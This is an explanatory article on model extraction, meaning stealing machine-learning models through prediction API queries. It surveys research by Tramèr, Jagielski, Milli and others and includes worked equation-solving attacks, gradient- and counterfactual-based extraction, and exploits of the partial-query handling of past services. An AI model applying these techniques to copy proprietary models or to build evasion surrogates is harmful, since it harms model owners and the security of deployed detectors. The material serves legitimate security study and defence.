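# Model extraction: copying a machine-learning model through queries to its prediction API

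## What model extraction is and how success is measured

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its predictions, without being able to look inside it. Companies commonly collect data, train a model at some expense, keep it secret and sell its predictions over the internet. Each prediction reveals some information about the model, so with enough of them an outsider can sometimes work out the model's parameters or train an imitation that gives much the same answers.

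Lowd and Meek described an attack of this kind on simple classifiers in 2005, but most of the research dates from 2016 onwards, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues extracted models from the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. They used models trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's.

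### Models and their outputs

A model here is a function f that takes a feature vector x, a list of d values describing one case, and returns an output f(x). A bank's credit model might take an applicant's age and income, which are continuous features, and type of housing, a categorical feature with a few permitted values. If the output is one of c classes, such as "will repay" or "will default", the model is a classifier. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another. Many classifiers return confidence values along with the label. These are the probabilities the model assigns to the classes, and the label is the class with the highest probability.

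The output of f for a given input depends on its parameters, the numbers that a training algorithm sets by fitting the model to examples with known answers. In a neural network, the parameters are mostly weights, which multiply the values passing from one layer to the next. Hyperparameters are settings of the training process, such as how strongly to penalise large weights. The architecture is the number, type and size of the layers.

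A neural network classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, z_c into probabilities, giving class i the value exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 give the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the probabilities can work out the differences between the logits but not the logits themselves.

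### The attacker

A data owner trains a target model, f, and puts it behind a prediction API, which accepts an input and returns the model's prediction. The attacker has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters, code or training data. The attacker submits q inputs x₁, …, x_q, collects the answers f(x₁), …, f(x_q), and uses these pairs to build a surrogate model, f̂. Tramèr and colleagues define the goal as an f̂ that closely matches f, built with as few queries as possible. The query budget is the number of queries that the attacker can afford or that the owner allows. *PRADA* (2018), a paper on defending neural networks against extraction, applies the same threat model beyond cloud services to phones and cameras, where platform security may prevent anyone from copying the model off the device while its prediction interface stays open.

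Model extraction is also called "model stealing", and Oliynyk and colleagues list "reverse-engineering attack", "copy attack" and "inference attack" among the other synonyms. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, calls it "parameter inference", which describes only part of the field. Some attackers want the target's parameters, architecture or hyperparameters, and they succeed if the values they recover are close to the true ones. Others want a model that behaves like the target, whatever its internals. A copy with the target's architecture and parameters will also behave like it, but a decision tree might imitate a neural network tolerably well without sharing any of its parameters. Tramèr and colleagues mostly confine themselves to what they call proper extraction, in which the extracted model f̂ belongs to the same class of models as the target f.

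Model extraction targets the model, whereas membership inference and model inversion target its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines membership inference as determining whether a particular record was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs representative examples of the training data. An attacker can also obtain the model without querying it, by copying the weight file from a server, which *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes as direct theft.

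An attacker with black-box access may or may not already know the model class (such as logistic regression or a decision tree), the architecture, the training algorithm and its hyperparameters, how the service turns raw inputs into features, and what the training data looked like. Published attacks differ greatly in what they assume. Tramèr and colleagues assume no knowledge of the training data beyond what the API supplies, such as summary statistics. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) requires the attacker to know the architecture, submit arbitrary numerical inputs, and receive unprocessed outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

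Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sort the attacker's advantages into domain knowledge, deployment knowledge and model access. Domain knowledge concerns the task. Someone attacking an image classifier knows, for example, that shifting a photograph of a dog slightly doesn't change its correct label, and may also have many unlabelled photographs. An attacker without them must use synthetic queries, which are inputs made up for the attack. Deployment knowledge concerns the target, for instance that its owner built it on top of a public model. Model access concerns how much each answer reveals, ranging from the label alone, to the label with its score, the scores of the top k classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits.

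The term "black-box" alone gives little information about what a service reveals. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, found that authors use it both for services that return only a class and for services that return the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature. Both kinds of service hide the parameters, but for a linear model one such gradient is enough to identify the weight vector.

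Attacks also differ in what the attacker can submit. With direct queries, the attacker chooses the feature vector x and receives f(x). With indirect queries, the attacker can submit only a raw input M, such as the text of an e-mail. The service first applies a feature-extraction function ex, so the answer is f(ex(M)). If ex counts how often each word occurs, two e-mails with the same words in a different order produce the same vector, and no e-mail produces a vector with half an occurrence of "refund". An attack that needs freely chosen points in feature space may therefore be impossible, or the attacker may first have to work out what ex does, which the service need not disclose.

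### Motives

Tramèr and colleagues describe three motives for extraction, the simplest of which is to avoid query charges. A customer who expects to need more predictions than extraction requires can extract the model first and then run the copy free of charge. Both the model's owner and the hosting service can lose money this way. Some services may recover the cost of training through later prediction fees, which a user can avoid by training a model there and promptly extracting it.

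Another motive is to learn about the training data. Model inversion and similar attacks often work better when the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, so extraction can be a first step towards them. Some kinds of model also include training records directly, so successfully extracting such a model leaks some of those records. The last motive is evasion. An attacker with a good copy of a spam filter or malware detector can test variants in private until one gets past the copy, before sending it to the real system.

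Jagielski and colleagues reduce these to two kinds of attacker, one motivated by theft and the other by reconnaissance. The distinction is useful because the two want different copies. A thief wants correct answers and has no reason to preserve the target's mistakes, while someone planning to evade a detector mainly wants the copy to reproduce them.

### Agreement with the target and agreement with the truth

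Write d(f(x), f̂(x)) for the disagreement on one input: 0 if the target and the surrogate give the same label, 1 if they differ. Tramèr and colleagues average this quantity in two ways. The test error is its average over a test set D of ordinary cases, distributed like the training data:

test error = Σ d(f(x), f̂(x)) / |D|, summed over the x in D.

The uniform error is the same average over a set U of inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole feature space. The paper's experiments used 10,000 such inputs. The uniform error estimates the fraction of the space on which the models disagree. The paper calls one minus either error "extraction accuracy", which can mislead because neither error uses the true answers. Later authors mostly call it "fidelity".

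Two models can also give the same label with different probabilities. If the target gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then d is 0 because the labels match. To compare the probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues use the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.3 in this example.

The taxonomy of Jagielski and colleagues has three realistic goals, in ascending order of difficulty:

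- Accuracy is the probability that f̂(x) is the true label y, for cases (x, y) drawn from the real task.
- Fidelity is the probability that f̂(x) and f(x) agree, for inputs x drawn from some stated distribution. The definition allows any measure of similarity between outputs; Jagielski and colleagues use agreement of labels.
- Functional equivalence requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain.

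Surrogates with the same accuracy can differ widely in fidelity. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases with two possible answers, the target is right on 900 and the surrogate on 880. The two models agree wherever both are right or both are wrong. If the surrogate repeats all 100 of the target's errors and adds 20 of its own, they differ on 20 cases and fidelity is 98%. If they never err on the same case, they differ on 100 + 120 = 220 cases and fidelity is 78%. If their errors were statistically independent, the expected result would be 12 shared errors, 196 disagreements and a fidelity of 80.4%, so a fidelity of 80% in this example would not be evidence that the surrogate had learned anything specific to the target. A surrogate that was right on all 1,000 cases would have a fidelity of only 90%.

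*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the same point with a drawing. The original model is a straight line that separates crosses from dots but leaves two of each on the wrong side. A nearly identical line that misclassifies the same four points has high fidelity. A tilted line that classifies all four correctly is more accurate but less faithful, and a thief would prefer it.

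Oliynyk and colleagues point out that fidelity is practical for an attacker to measure because it requires no true labels. The attacker can hold back some of the target's answers and check the surrogate against them. When outputs are real numbers, exact agreement is too strict a test, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* reports fidelity as R², which measures how much of the variation in the target's outputs is accounted for by the surrogate's outputs.

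### Ordinary inputs and the rest of the space

A fidelity figure should be read together with the inputs it was measured on. Ordinary data occupy a very small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a list drawn uniformly at random looks like static. Training constrains a model's answers near the data but leaves them largely free elsewhere, so two models that agree on photographs can disagree on static. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies on the same set of answers from a target, varying only the randomness of training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images and 60.2% of uniformly random inputs.

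Tramèr and colleagues saw a milder gap in a small neural network trained on census records, where an early surrogate agreed with the target on 98.17% of test cases and 94.32% of uniform inputs. The gap was reversed for a spam-classifying decision tree, which their copy matched on 100.00% of uniform inputs but only 87.20% of test e-mails. The parts of the tree that the copy got wrong must have covered almost none of the feature space but handled about an eighth of the test e-mails, so high agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee high agreement on the other.

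When a surrogate is meant for evasion, the relevant inputs are adversarial examples, which are altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. Oliynyk and colleagues define transferability as the share of adversarial examples made for the surrogate that also fool the target. A surrogate's test error does not necessarily predict its transferability.

### Equivalence, exact and approximate

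For many neural networks, recovering every weight exactly as the owner has it is impossible from queries alone, no matter how many queries an attacker makes. Jagielski and colleagues consider networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and the bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. An attacker can at best identify the family of networks that compute the same function, and recovering any member of that family achieves functional equivalence.

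Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that an attacker's copy f̂ is functionally equivalent to the target model f. If the two agree on 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs, they could still disagree on up to 0.03% of the input space, at the usual 95% confidence, and those inputs may matter. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero almost everywhere; with 8-bit inputs, twelve hidden units are enough for a function that is non-zero on at most one input in about 4.3 billion. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when the weights of both are known, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The theorem covers checking equivalence, although NIST reports it as a proof that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard.

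Computers also round numbers, so in practice a copy can't be expected to match the original exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S if their outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction 1 − δ of S. Strict equivalence means both ε and δ are zero. With δ = 0 and a small ε, the copy's outputs are within ε of the original's everywhere in S. They also report the largest error in any single extracted weight, which directly measures how accurately the parameters were recovered.

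All these figures depend on the query budget, and a raw count of queries makes attacks on small models look more efficient. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend dividing the count by the number of parameters in the target. The surrogate that reached 98.17% agreement with the census network took 1,112 queries, or about half a query for each of the network's 2,225 unknown parameters.

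## Why prediction APIs are exposed

How much a customer learns about a model from each query depends on seemingly minor details of the interface, such as the number of decimal places in a probability or how the service handles a blank field.

### Labels and confidence values

A classifier's API returns at least the predicted class. With c classes, one label carries at most log₂(c) bits of information, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten. It carries less when the attacker could have guessed it. If 99% of queries return "will repay" and 1% return "will default", each label carries only 0.08 bits on average. With label-only access, the most informative inputs are therefore those whose label the attacker can't predict, which lie near the decision boundary.

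Confidence values reveal much more. The c probabilities sum to one, so the last follows from the others and each answer contains up to c − 1 independent real numbers. Each number can serve as an equation whose unknowns are the model's parameters. Binary logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant β (the intercept) and converts the total into a probability p. Reversing the conversion gives

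ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β,

which is a linear equation in w and β for anyone who knows x and p. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries settle them.

Suppose that such a model has 20 features. Its labels depend only on the decision boundary, and 20 ratios between the model's 21 parameters determine where that boundary lies. Specifying each ratio to 16 bits takes 320 bits in total, so a label-only attack needs at least 320 queries to guarantee recovering the ratios to that precision. With sufficiently precise confidence values, 21 queries are enough to recover all the parameters, including their overall scale, which has no effect on the labels.

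The equations are less useful for a decision tree, which puts each input through a series of tests (is income above 30,000?) until it reaches an end point, or leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer, so further queries to that leaf yield no new equation. But if the API returns confidences of 0.91342 and 0.87706 for two inputs, the attacker knows that they reached different leaves. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence together as an identifier for each leaf, though different leaves can share an identifier. One tree that predicts how people like their steak cooked had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct identifiers.

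An API's exposure also depends on how many digits it reports. In 2016 BigML reported confidences to 5 decimal places (roughly 17 bits per value) and Amazon to 16 significant digits (roughly 53 bits). High precision also lets an attacker measure how steeply the output changes in a given direction, by submitting two nearly identical inputs and dividing the difference in outputs by the distance between the inputs. If the service rounds heavily, the two outputs may be the same, and the slope then appears to be zero.

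### Partial queries

Someone applying for credit may leave out their income, and a service that rejected every incomplete record would be of limited use. The services that Tramèr and colleagues examined supported partial queries, which omit some features, to varying degrees. A service can make a prediction without a feature in several ways, and the methods that BigML and Amazon chose both helped the attacker.

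BigML's decision trees store an output value at every node, including the internal nodes, which test features. A query that omits some features moves down the tree until it reaches a test on a missing feature, and the service returns the value stored there. A query with no features stops at the root, the first test. The attacker can then send queries that each specify one feature. The output normally changes only for the feature tested at the root, because no other feature gets the query past it. Repeating the procedure lower down reveals the tree one test at a time. This took fewer queries than using complete inputs on seven of the eight trees that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

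Amazon's logistic regression handled missing features differently. By default, it converted each feature into a set of indicators, each equal to 0 or 1. Type of housing had one indicator per category, and a numerical feature such as age had one per bin, with an equal share of the training records in each bin. If a query omitted a feature, the service set all of that feature's indicators to 0. A query that gives only the applicant's age therefore leaves two terms in the sum, the intercept and the coefficient of one age bin. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.40 when every feature is missing and 0.55 when the attacker specifies only an age of 35. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are −0.41 and 0.20, and the difference between them, 0.61, is the coefficient of that age bin.

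Complete queries can't isolate coefficients like this because each one sets exactly one age indicator to 1. Adding 1 to every age coefficient and subtracting 1 from the intercept would leave the predictions for all complete queries unchanged.

Tramèr and colleagues found nothing in Amazon's documentation about how it encoded categories or handled missing features. They guessed how each worked, attempted an extraction using those guesses and checked whether the copy agreed with the target. They found that BigML's logistic regression added separate predictors for missing values instead of setting the omitted features to zero.

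### What the service publishes about the model

Some API responses contain more than a prediction. BigML's responses included a list called "fields", which named every feature that appeared either in the query or on the query's path through the decision tree. When a partial query stopped at an internal node, the only listed feature that the attacker hadn't supplied was the one tested there. The attacker could therefore identify that feature with a single query instead of trying every feature in turn.

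Customers also need the names and types of the features to write a valid query. Some services also disclosed the model class and training settings, and BigML gave the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data. An attacker can use the range as the starting interval when searching for a threshold. If the threshold lies between 0 and 100, repeatedly halving the interval finds it to within 0.001 in 17 queries. The attacker can use the mean and standard deviation to reproduce any rescaling that the service applies to its inputs, and to create synthetic queries that look more like real cases.

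An attacker can sometimes recover statistics about the training data even when the service keeps them private. Tramèr and colleagues located the edges of Amazon's bins by varying one feature at a time and noting where the output changed. Since each bin held an equal share of the training records, the edges showed how that feature was distributed in the confidential data.

### Speed and price

AWS's *Amazon Machine Learning Key Concepts* distinguishes batch predictions, in which the service processes many inputs asynchronously, from real-time predictions, in which it answers one input at a time. An attacker who can choose all the queries in advance can submit them as a single batch, but one who bases each query on the previous answer has to wait for every reply. In 2016 each reply took about 100 milliseconds at Amazon and 500 at BigML, so 10,000 successive queries would have taken roughly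 17 and 83 minutes respectively. Batches weren't always quicker. Amazon's batch system had a large overhead, so Tramèr and colleagues used real-time predictions even for an attack suited to a batch.

The same 10,000 queries would have cost $1 at Amazon, at least $5 at Google, and at least $1 to $50 at BigML, depending on the subscription. Model owners who sold predictions through Google or BigML could charge more.

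### The services compared in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues compiled the following comparison from the documentation available at the time. They projected the model types for Google from the file format Google had announced it would support.

| Service | Could users download the model? | Could owners charge others for queries? | Confidence values? | Model types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | No | Yes | Logistic regression |
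| Microsoft | No | No | Yes | Logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks, decision trees |
| BigML | Yes | Yes | Yes | Logistic regression, decision trees |
| PredictionIO | Yes | No | No | Logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes | Logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks, decision trees |

Extraction matters most where users can't download the model or where its owner can sell access to it. On BigML, for example, an owner could set up a model as a black box and charge other users for its predictions.

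The table is now out of date. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning*, the company no longer updates that service or accepts new users, and directs customers to Amazon SageMaker AI instead. A prediction in the old service's interface still has fields for a label and a set of scores. Commercial platforms have also offered explanations of individual predictions, which the 2016 comparison did not cover. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on private inputs that exploited such explanations from services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM.

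### Gradients

An explanation here means information about why a model gave a particular answer. For image classifiers, a common type is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the prediction. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, a list of d numbers that measure how fast the output changes as each feature increases.

In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector w. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that logistic regression is hardly any safer. Its gradient is w multiplied by p(1 − p), and the attacker knows p from the prediction, so one gradient and one prediction reveal every weight.

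Their main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and no bias terms:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), summed over the h units.

Aᵢ holds the weights going into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight coming out. The unit is active when Aᵢ·x is positive. As long as the same units stay active, the gradient is constant and equals the sum of wᵢAᵢ over those units. The attack looks for places where it jumps:

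1. Choose a random line through the input space and compare the gradients at points along it.
2. If two gradients differ, at least one unit has switched on or off between those points. Halve the interval until it is so short that it very probably contains only one switch.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other. Everything cancels except the contribution of the unit that switched, leaving wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ.
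4. Repeat until all h units have turned up, then use 2h ordinary predictions to work out the signs.

With high probability this produces a functionally equivalent surrogate, using a number of queries that grows as h log h. The proof requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs. The query count doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because each gradient contains one number per input. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights. An attacker who sees only predictions gets one number per query, so needs tens of thousands of queries, whereas 100 gradients with their predictions contain 78,500 numbers.

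For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, copying a convolutional network to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. For a similar network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 prediction queries. The saving fell to about tenfold for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 surrogate was trained to copy a VGG11 target. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages them over several noisy versions of the input, made practically no difference.

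These experiments measured the surrogates' accuracy, but not how faithfully they reproduced the targets' mistakes. Counting queries may also exaggerate the advantage of gradients, since much of the saving may arise because each answer contains more numbers. Ten gradients for a 784-pixel image contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions over ten classes contain 9,000 independent probabilities. Gradients had a clearer advantage when the attacker had no real images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a copy of the MNIST network with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%.

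Later work on larger networks found a smaller but still substantial reduction in queries. Oksuz and colleagues report that MEGEX, an attack that generates all of its own inputs, reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries with gradients, while a comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million. MEGEX worked less well on CIFAR-10 with SmoothGrad, so Milli and colleagues' finding about blurred gradients doesn't hold for every attack.

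### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different answer. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan at an income of 32,000. The explanation gives an attacker a point just across the decision boundary. If the model is linear and the service returns the nearest such point in straight-line distance, the line from the original input to that point is perpendicular to the boundary, so a single counterfactual gives the boundary's position and orientation.

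With other models, attackers can use counterfactuals as extra training examples. In one study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues obtained a surrogate with about 93% fidelity on census data after 1,000 queries, knowing only the distribution of each individual feature. Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests exactly, but their attack needs the nearest counterfactual within a region that the attacker specifies. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider this option rare in deployed services.

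### How much explanations add

A successful attack that uses explanations doesn't prove that the explanations were responsible. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks through explanations, 13 of them on extraction, and found that many also changed the query strategy, the training method or the surrogate's architecture. They propose measuring the marginal leakage instead:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

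M measures the success of an attack A, for example by its fidelity. The attacker receives predictions o, has background knowledge K and can make Q queries. Only the first term includes the explanations e. In one of the review's cleaner comparisons, adding explanations to the surrogate's training raised its accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

Magara and colleagues made this kind of comparison for LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of explaining predictions on tabular data. SHAP gives each feature a positive or negative share of the prediction. LIME divides each numerical feature into bins and fits a simple model around the input, so it might report that an income between 20,000 and 35,000 counted against the applicant. Both methods rank the features, but only LIME supplies bin edges. An earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, started from a few real records, altered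 their highest-ranked features and sent the altered records to the model. With LIME, it used the bin edges to choose the new values.

Magara and colleagues varied these ingredients one at a time, on 30 combinations of dataset and model type. They allowed 1,000 queries for five of the datasets and 100 for the sixth. They counted an explanation and its prediction as one query, which if anything favoured explanations. On average, choosing features by SHAP's ranking gave a fidelity 0.16 percentage points lower than choosing them at random, and LIME's ranking gave one 0.64 points lower. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, although rankings raised fidelity by up to 9.8 points in some combinations and lowered it by up to 15.4 in others.

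The bin edges helped the attacker by 6.66 points on average, and by 40.9 for a logistic regression on a crop dataset. But LIME's default edges are the quartiles of a background dataset and don't depend on the model, so an attacker with similar records can calculate their own. In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, the attacker's own edges worked as well as the service's. On the crop data, one record per class was almost always enough to match the service's edges. The service's edges had a clear advantage, averaging 5.41 points, only when the attacker had records from at most 40% of the classes. Like the feature ranges that BigML published, LIME's bin edges describe the data and help an attacker decide where to query.

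This evidence covers one way of using LIME and SHAP. The attacker has some relevant records, receives probabilities and trains a surrogate of the same type as the target. The evidence doesn't extend to neural networks. It also doesn't contradict the results for gradients and counterfactuals, which contain information about the model itself.

### The conflict with honest use

An owner could close many of these channels by accepting only complete inputs and returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues consider this change simple to make if customers can manage without confidence values and incomplete inputs, but many can't. A bank might need confidence values to approve confident predictions automatically and pass doubtful ones to its staff. A hospital may need a prediction before all the test results have arrived.

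Explanations are even harder to withhold. Milli and colleagues note that demand for them is growing in medical diagnosis, employment and criminal justice, and argue that the secrecy of models is a major reason. They also point out that researchers have no agreed measure of an explanation's quality, so it is hard to say how much quality an owner should sacrifice for a given amount of protection. Quality and protection conflict directly in counterfactual explanations. Seeing several different routes to approval helps a rejected applicant more than seeing one, but Aïvodji and colleagues found that providing them also makes extraction easier.

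Withholding explanations doesn't necessarily protect a model. When Magara and colleagues withheld LIME's bin edges, the AUTOLYCUS attack's fidelity on the crop logistic regression model fell from 80.4% to 39.5%. But their own attack, CUTPURSE, reached 91.6% on the same task without using explanations. It calculates its own bin edges, generates more varied queries and searches for the boundary between differently labelled records.

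Gradients take more queries to replace. An attacker who receives precise confidence values can estimate the gradient for a record with d features by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes d + 1 queries. That is 21 queries for a record with 20 features and 785 for a 784-pixel image, so withholding gradients protects an image classifier much more than a small tabular model.

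## Solving equations for the parameters of logistic models and small networks

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr and colleagues, describes an equation-solving attack that treats confidence values as equations in the model's parameters. The attack copied logistic regression models almost perfectly with at most one query per parameter. It needed about five queries per parameter to copy small neural networks nearly as well.

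### Binary logistic regression

A binary logistic regression converts its logit t = w·x + β into a probability p with the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Applying the inverse, ln(p / (1 − p)), to each confidence value gives a linear equation in w and β.

Suppose that the secret model has two features, with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query | Confidence returned | Logit | Equation |
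|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ ≈ 2 and w₂ ≈ −1. Because the confidences here are rounded to four digits, the calculation produces 1.9992, −1.0003 and 0.5002, and more digits would reduce the errors.

Recovering a model with d features takes d + 1 queries, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. The queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would fail because they lie on one line and reveal only β and the sum w₁ + w₂. Inputs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never have this problem. The attacker should also avoid inputs that produce extreme logits. A logit of 40 corresponds to a probability so close to 1 that 64-bit arithmetic stores it as exactly 1, and the attacker can't recover the logit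 from that.

The size of the training set makes no difference to the number of queries. Tramèr and colleagues trained a model on about 34,000 census records to predict income, and 109 queries were enough to extract it because it has 108 features. Across six binary datasets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same label as its target on all tested inputs, both ordinary and uniformly random, and the probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the largest of these extractions would have cost less than 10 cents.

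To copy the model's labels, an attacker may also need to find the cut-off score. According to AWS's *Requesting Real-time Predictions*, Amazon's service assigns a label by comparing the score with a cut-off, which is 0.5 unless the owner changes it. The cut-off doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't appear in the equations. But once the attacker knows w and β, they can construct inputs with any score they choose and find the cut-off by binary search.

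### More than two classes

A softmax regression with c classes and d input features has a weight vector wᵢ and an intercept βᵢ for each class, for a total of c(d + 1) parameters. The logit of class i is wᵢ·x + βᵢ. Each query returns c probabilities, one for each class. The probability fᵢ(x) of class i depends on all the parameters because softmax divides by a sum over every class.

A one-vs-rest model instead trains a separate binary logistic regression for each class against all the others, then divides each output by their total so that the probabilities add up to one. In both cases the equations are non-linear. Tramèr and colleagues solve them numerically by choosing parameters for the surrogate f̂ that minimise a loss, a measure of how badly f̂ fits the answers:

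loss = −Σₓ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ln f̂ᵢ(x), summed over the queries x and the classes i.

For each query, the inner sum is smallest when the surrogate's probabilities equal the target's. An optimiser starts from arbitrary parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the loss. Model owners train logistic regressions in almost the same way, but fit them to the true labels instead of a target's probabilities, so an attacker can adapt ordinary training software.

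Adding the same vector to every wᵢ doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The attacker can make the solution unique by adding a small penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. For softmax models, the penalised loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), so an optimiser that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point wherever it starts.

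Although the paper describes the system as having no analytic solution, an attacker who sees all the softmax probabilities can make it linear by taking the logarithm of a ratio:

ln(fᵢ(x) / fⱼ(x)) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ).

With exact probabilities, d + 1 queries therefore determine all the differences between the classes' parameters, and every prediction depends only on those differences. A model with 105 features and five classes has 530 parameters but requires only 106 queries. This method doesn't work for one-vs-rest models, where the ratio of two class probabilities is a ratio of two sigmoids.

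The paper's main comparison used census records with exactly those dimensions, and the models predicted a person's race. The last three columns give the share of test cases and of uniformly random inputs on which the copy's label matched the target's, and the time taken to solve the equations on a laptop:

| Target | Parameters | Queries | Test cases | Uniform inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
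| Softmax | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% | 2.6 s |
| Softmax | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 3.1 s |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 265 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 2.8 s |
| One-vs-rest | 530 | 530 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 3.5 s |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
| Neural network | 2,225 | 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

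The remaining disagreement in the first row probably comes from the numerical solution, since 265 exact answers are more than enough to determine the softmax model. On all the multiclass datasets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, one query per parameter gave a copy whose labels always matched and whose probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁷. That took 260 queries on average and 650 at most.

### Networks with one hidden layer

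The neural network in the table has a hidden layer of 20 units between its 105 inputs and its softmax output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a non-linear function to it. A network with h hidden units has dh + hc weights and h + c intercepts, or 2,225 parameters here. The attacker minimises the same loss as before, but over more unknowns.

Copying networks of this size with over 99.9% agreement took 5,410 queries on average. Reaching 100% agreement on the tested inputs took an average of 54,100, or roughly 50 per parameter. The attacker can still choose all these queries in advance and send them as one batch.

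Part of the difficulty is that the loss is no longer convex. Swapping two hidden units of a perfect copy, along with their weights, gives another perfect copy. If the loss were convex, the network halfway between the two would also be perfect. But both hidden units in that network have the same averaged weights, so it generally computes a different function and has a higher loss.

A loss with this shape can also have local minima, where the surrogate still disagrees with the target but every small change to its parameters makes the fit worse. An optimiser that only takes steps that reduce the loss stops there. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) shows that such minima can occur in networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, even when a network of the same form generated the answers. The result applies to the average loss over all inputs from a normal distribution,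 so more queries from that distribution would not remove the local minimum.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, explain what goes wrong in a simplified network that sums the outputs of its ReLU units. They ran training from 10,000 random starting points and found that the final losses clustered at a few distinct levels. At each level, a particular number of the surrogate's units pointed away from the target's units instead of towards them. The other units had shifted to compensate, so reversing a misdirected unit would at first have worsened the fit.

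Extra hidden units in the surrogate can help the optimiser escape these traps. With a target of 17 units, Huang and colleagues still saw the traps when the surrogate had 18 units, but with 19 they largely disappeared and most runs ended near zero loss. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) used surrogates four times as wide as the target and reliably reached almost zero loss, whereas surrogates of the target's width got stuck. To recover the target, they trained several wide surrogates and grouped hidden units with similar incoming weights. Units that recurred across the surrogates corresponded to the target's, and the rest were redundant. The recovered networks had layers less than 10% larger than the originals.

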